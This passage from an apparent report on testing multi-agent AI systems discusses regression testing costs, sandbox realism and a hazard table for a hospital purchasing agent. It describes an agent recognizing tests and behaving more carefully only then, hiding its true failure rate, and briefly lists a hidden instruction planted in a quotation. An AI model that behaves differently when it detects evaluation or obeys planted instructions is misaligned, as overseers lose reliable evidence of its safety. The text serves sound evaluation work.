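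A cheaper routine is to collect the situations that caused trouble before and rerun only those. Fifty situations with 20 runs each make 1,000 runs, or $4,000 per update. This would show whether an old hazard has returned, but it would reveal little about new ones, which are the main reason for testing an update. It seems sensible to run the short collection after every change and the full test at fixed intervals, and to keep permissions tighter between full tests.

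The surroundings can change even if the agents do not. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few other booking agents. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens of others for scarce places.

### When an agent recognizes a test

A sandbox differs from the real world in many small ways. The trucks may never meet traffic, the hospital may have no records from before last week, and every reply may arrive instantly. An agent may notice these clues and change its behavior. Training could have made it more careful in situations that look like tests, even if it has no intention to deceive.

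Suppose the purchasing agent would cause a shortage in 5 percent of ordinary weeks. In the sandbox, it recognizes the test in 90 percent of runs and makes no mistakes in those. It behaves as usual in the rest, so the testers observe shortages in only 0.5 percent of all runs. More runs would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be far too low.

Reid and colleagues recommend multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. A factor of five would give 2.5 percent here, which is half the true rate. If the testers see no failures, they should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead, because any factor times zero is zero. After 3,000 safe runs that limit is 1 in 1,000, and a factor of ten makes it 1 in 100. Testers can't determine how large the factor should be by running the simulation more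 times.

The 2026 report suggests checking for this problem by running the same task several times and changing only what testers tell the agent, for instance that this is a test, that this is real work or that nobody is monitoring it. If the agent behaves differently, its good results in tests deserve little trust. If it behaves the same, either it is consistent or it recognized the test every time, and the comparison cannot distinguish the two.

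Records from real work are better evidence than sandbox tests. If the purchasing agent queries 97 percent of strange forecasts in the sandbox but only 60 percent in a pilot, the hospital knows that the sandbox results overstate how often the agent queries them in real work. This comparison works for events frequent enough to count, such as queries and corrections, but it cannot confirm that a rare disaster is as rare as the sandbox results suggest.

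### Which method finds which hazard

Each method is good at finding different hazards in the hospital example.

| Hazard | Interface analysis | STPA | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is ten times too low | Yes, with "subtly incorrect" | Yes, as wrong feedback | Only if a tester inserts the error or it arises by chance |
| The hospital cancels its backup order too early | Unlikely, because each message is correct for its sender | Yes, if the analyst can learn what both agents assume | Likely, if the supplier's real agent takes part |
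| Backup orders inflate the forecast | Unlikely, because every order is genuine | Possible, if the analyst follows the loop over several weeks | Yes, if many hospitals take part for long enough |
| A quotation contains a hidden instruction | Yes, with "as well as", a traditional HAZOP guide word | Possible, as a cause of an unsafe order | Only if a tester plants one |

The single deviations are a sensible place to start because they take less than a day and need no cooperation beyond an agreed list of messages. They also give the testers a list of errors to insert in the sandbox, where most of the expensive runs would otherwise simulate uneventful weeks. STPA then narrows down what to observe. An analyst who suspects that "confirmed" means different things to the two agents can have the testers delay a payment and offer the stock to a second customer. A few hundred runs of that situation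 would reveal more about the hazard than thousands of ordinary weeks, in which payments mostly clear before anyone else wants the fluid.
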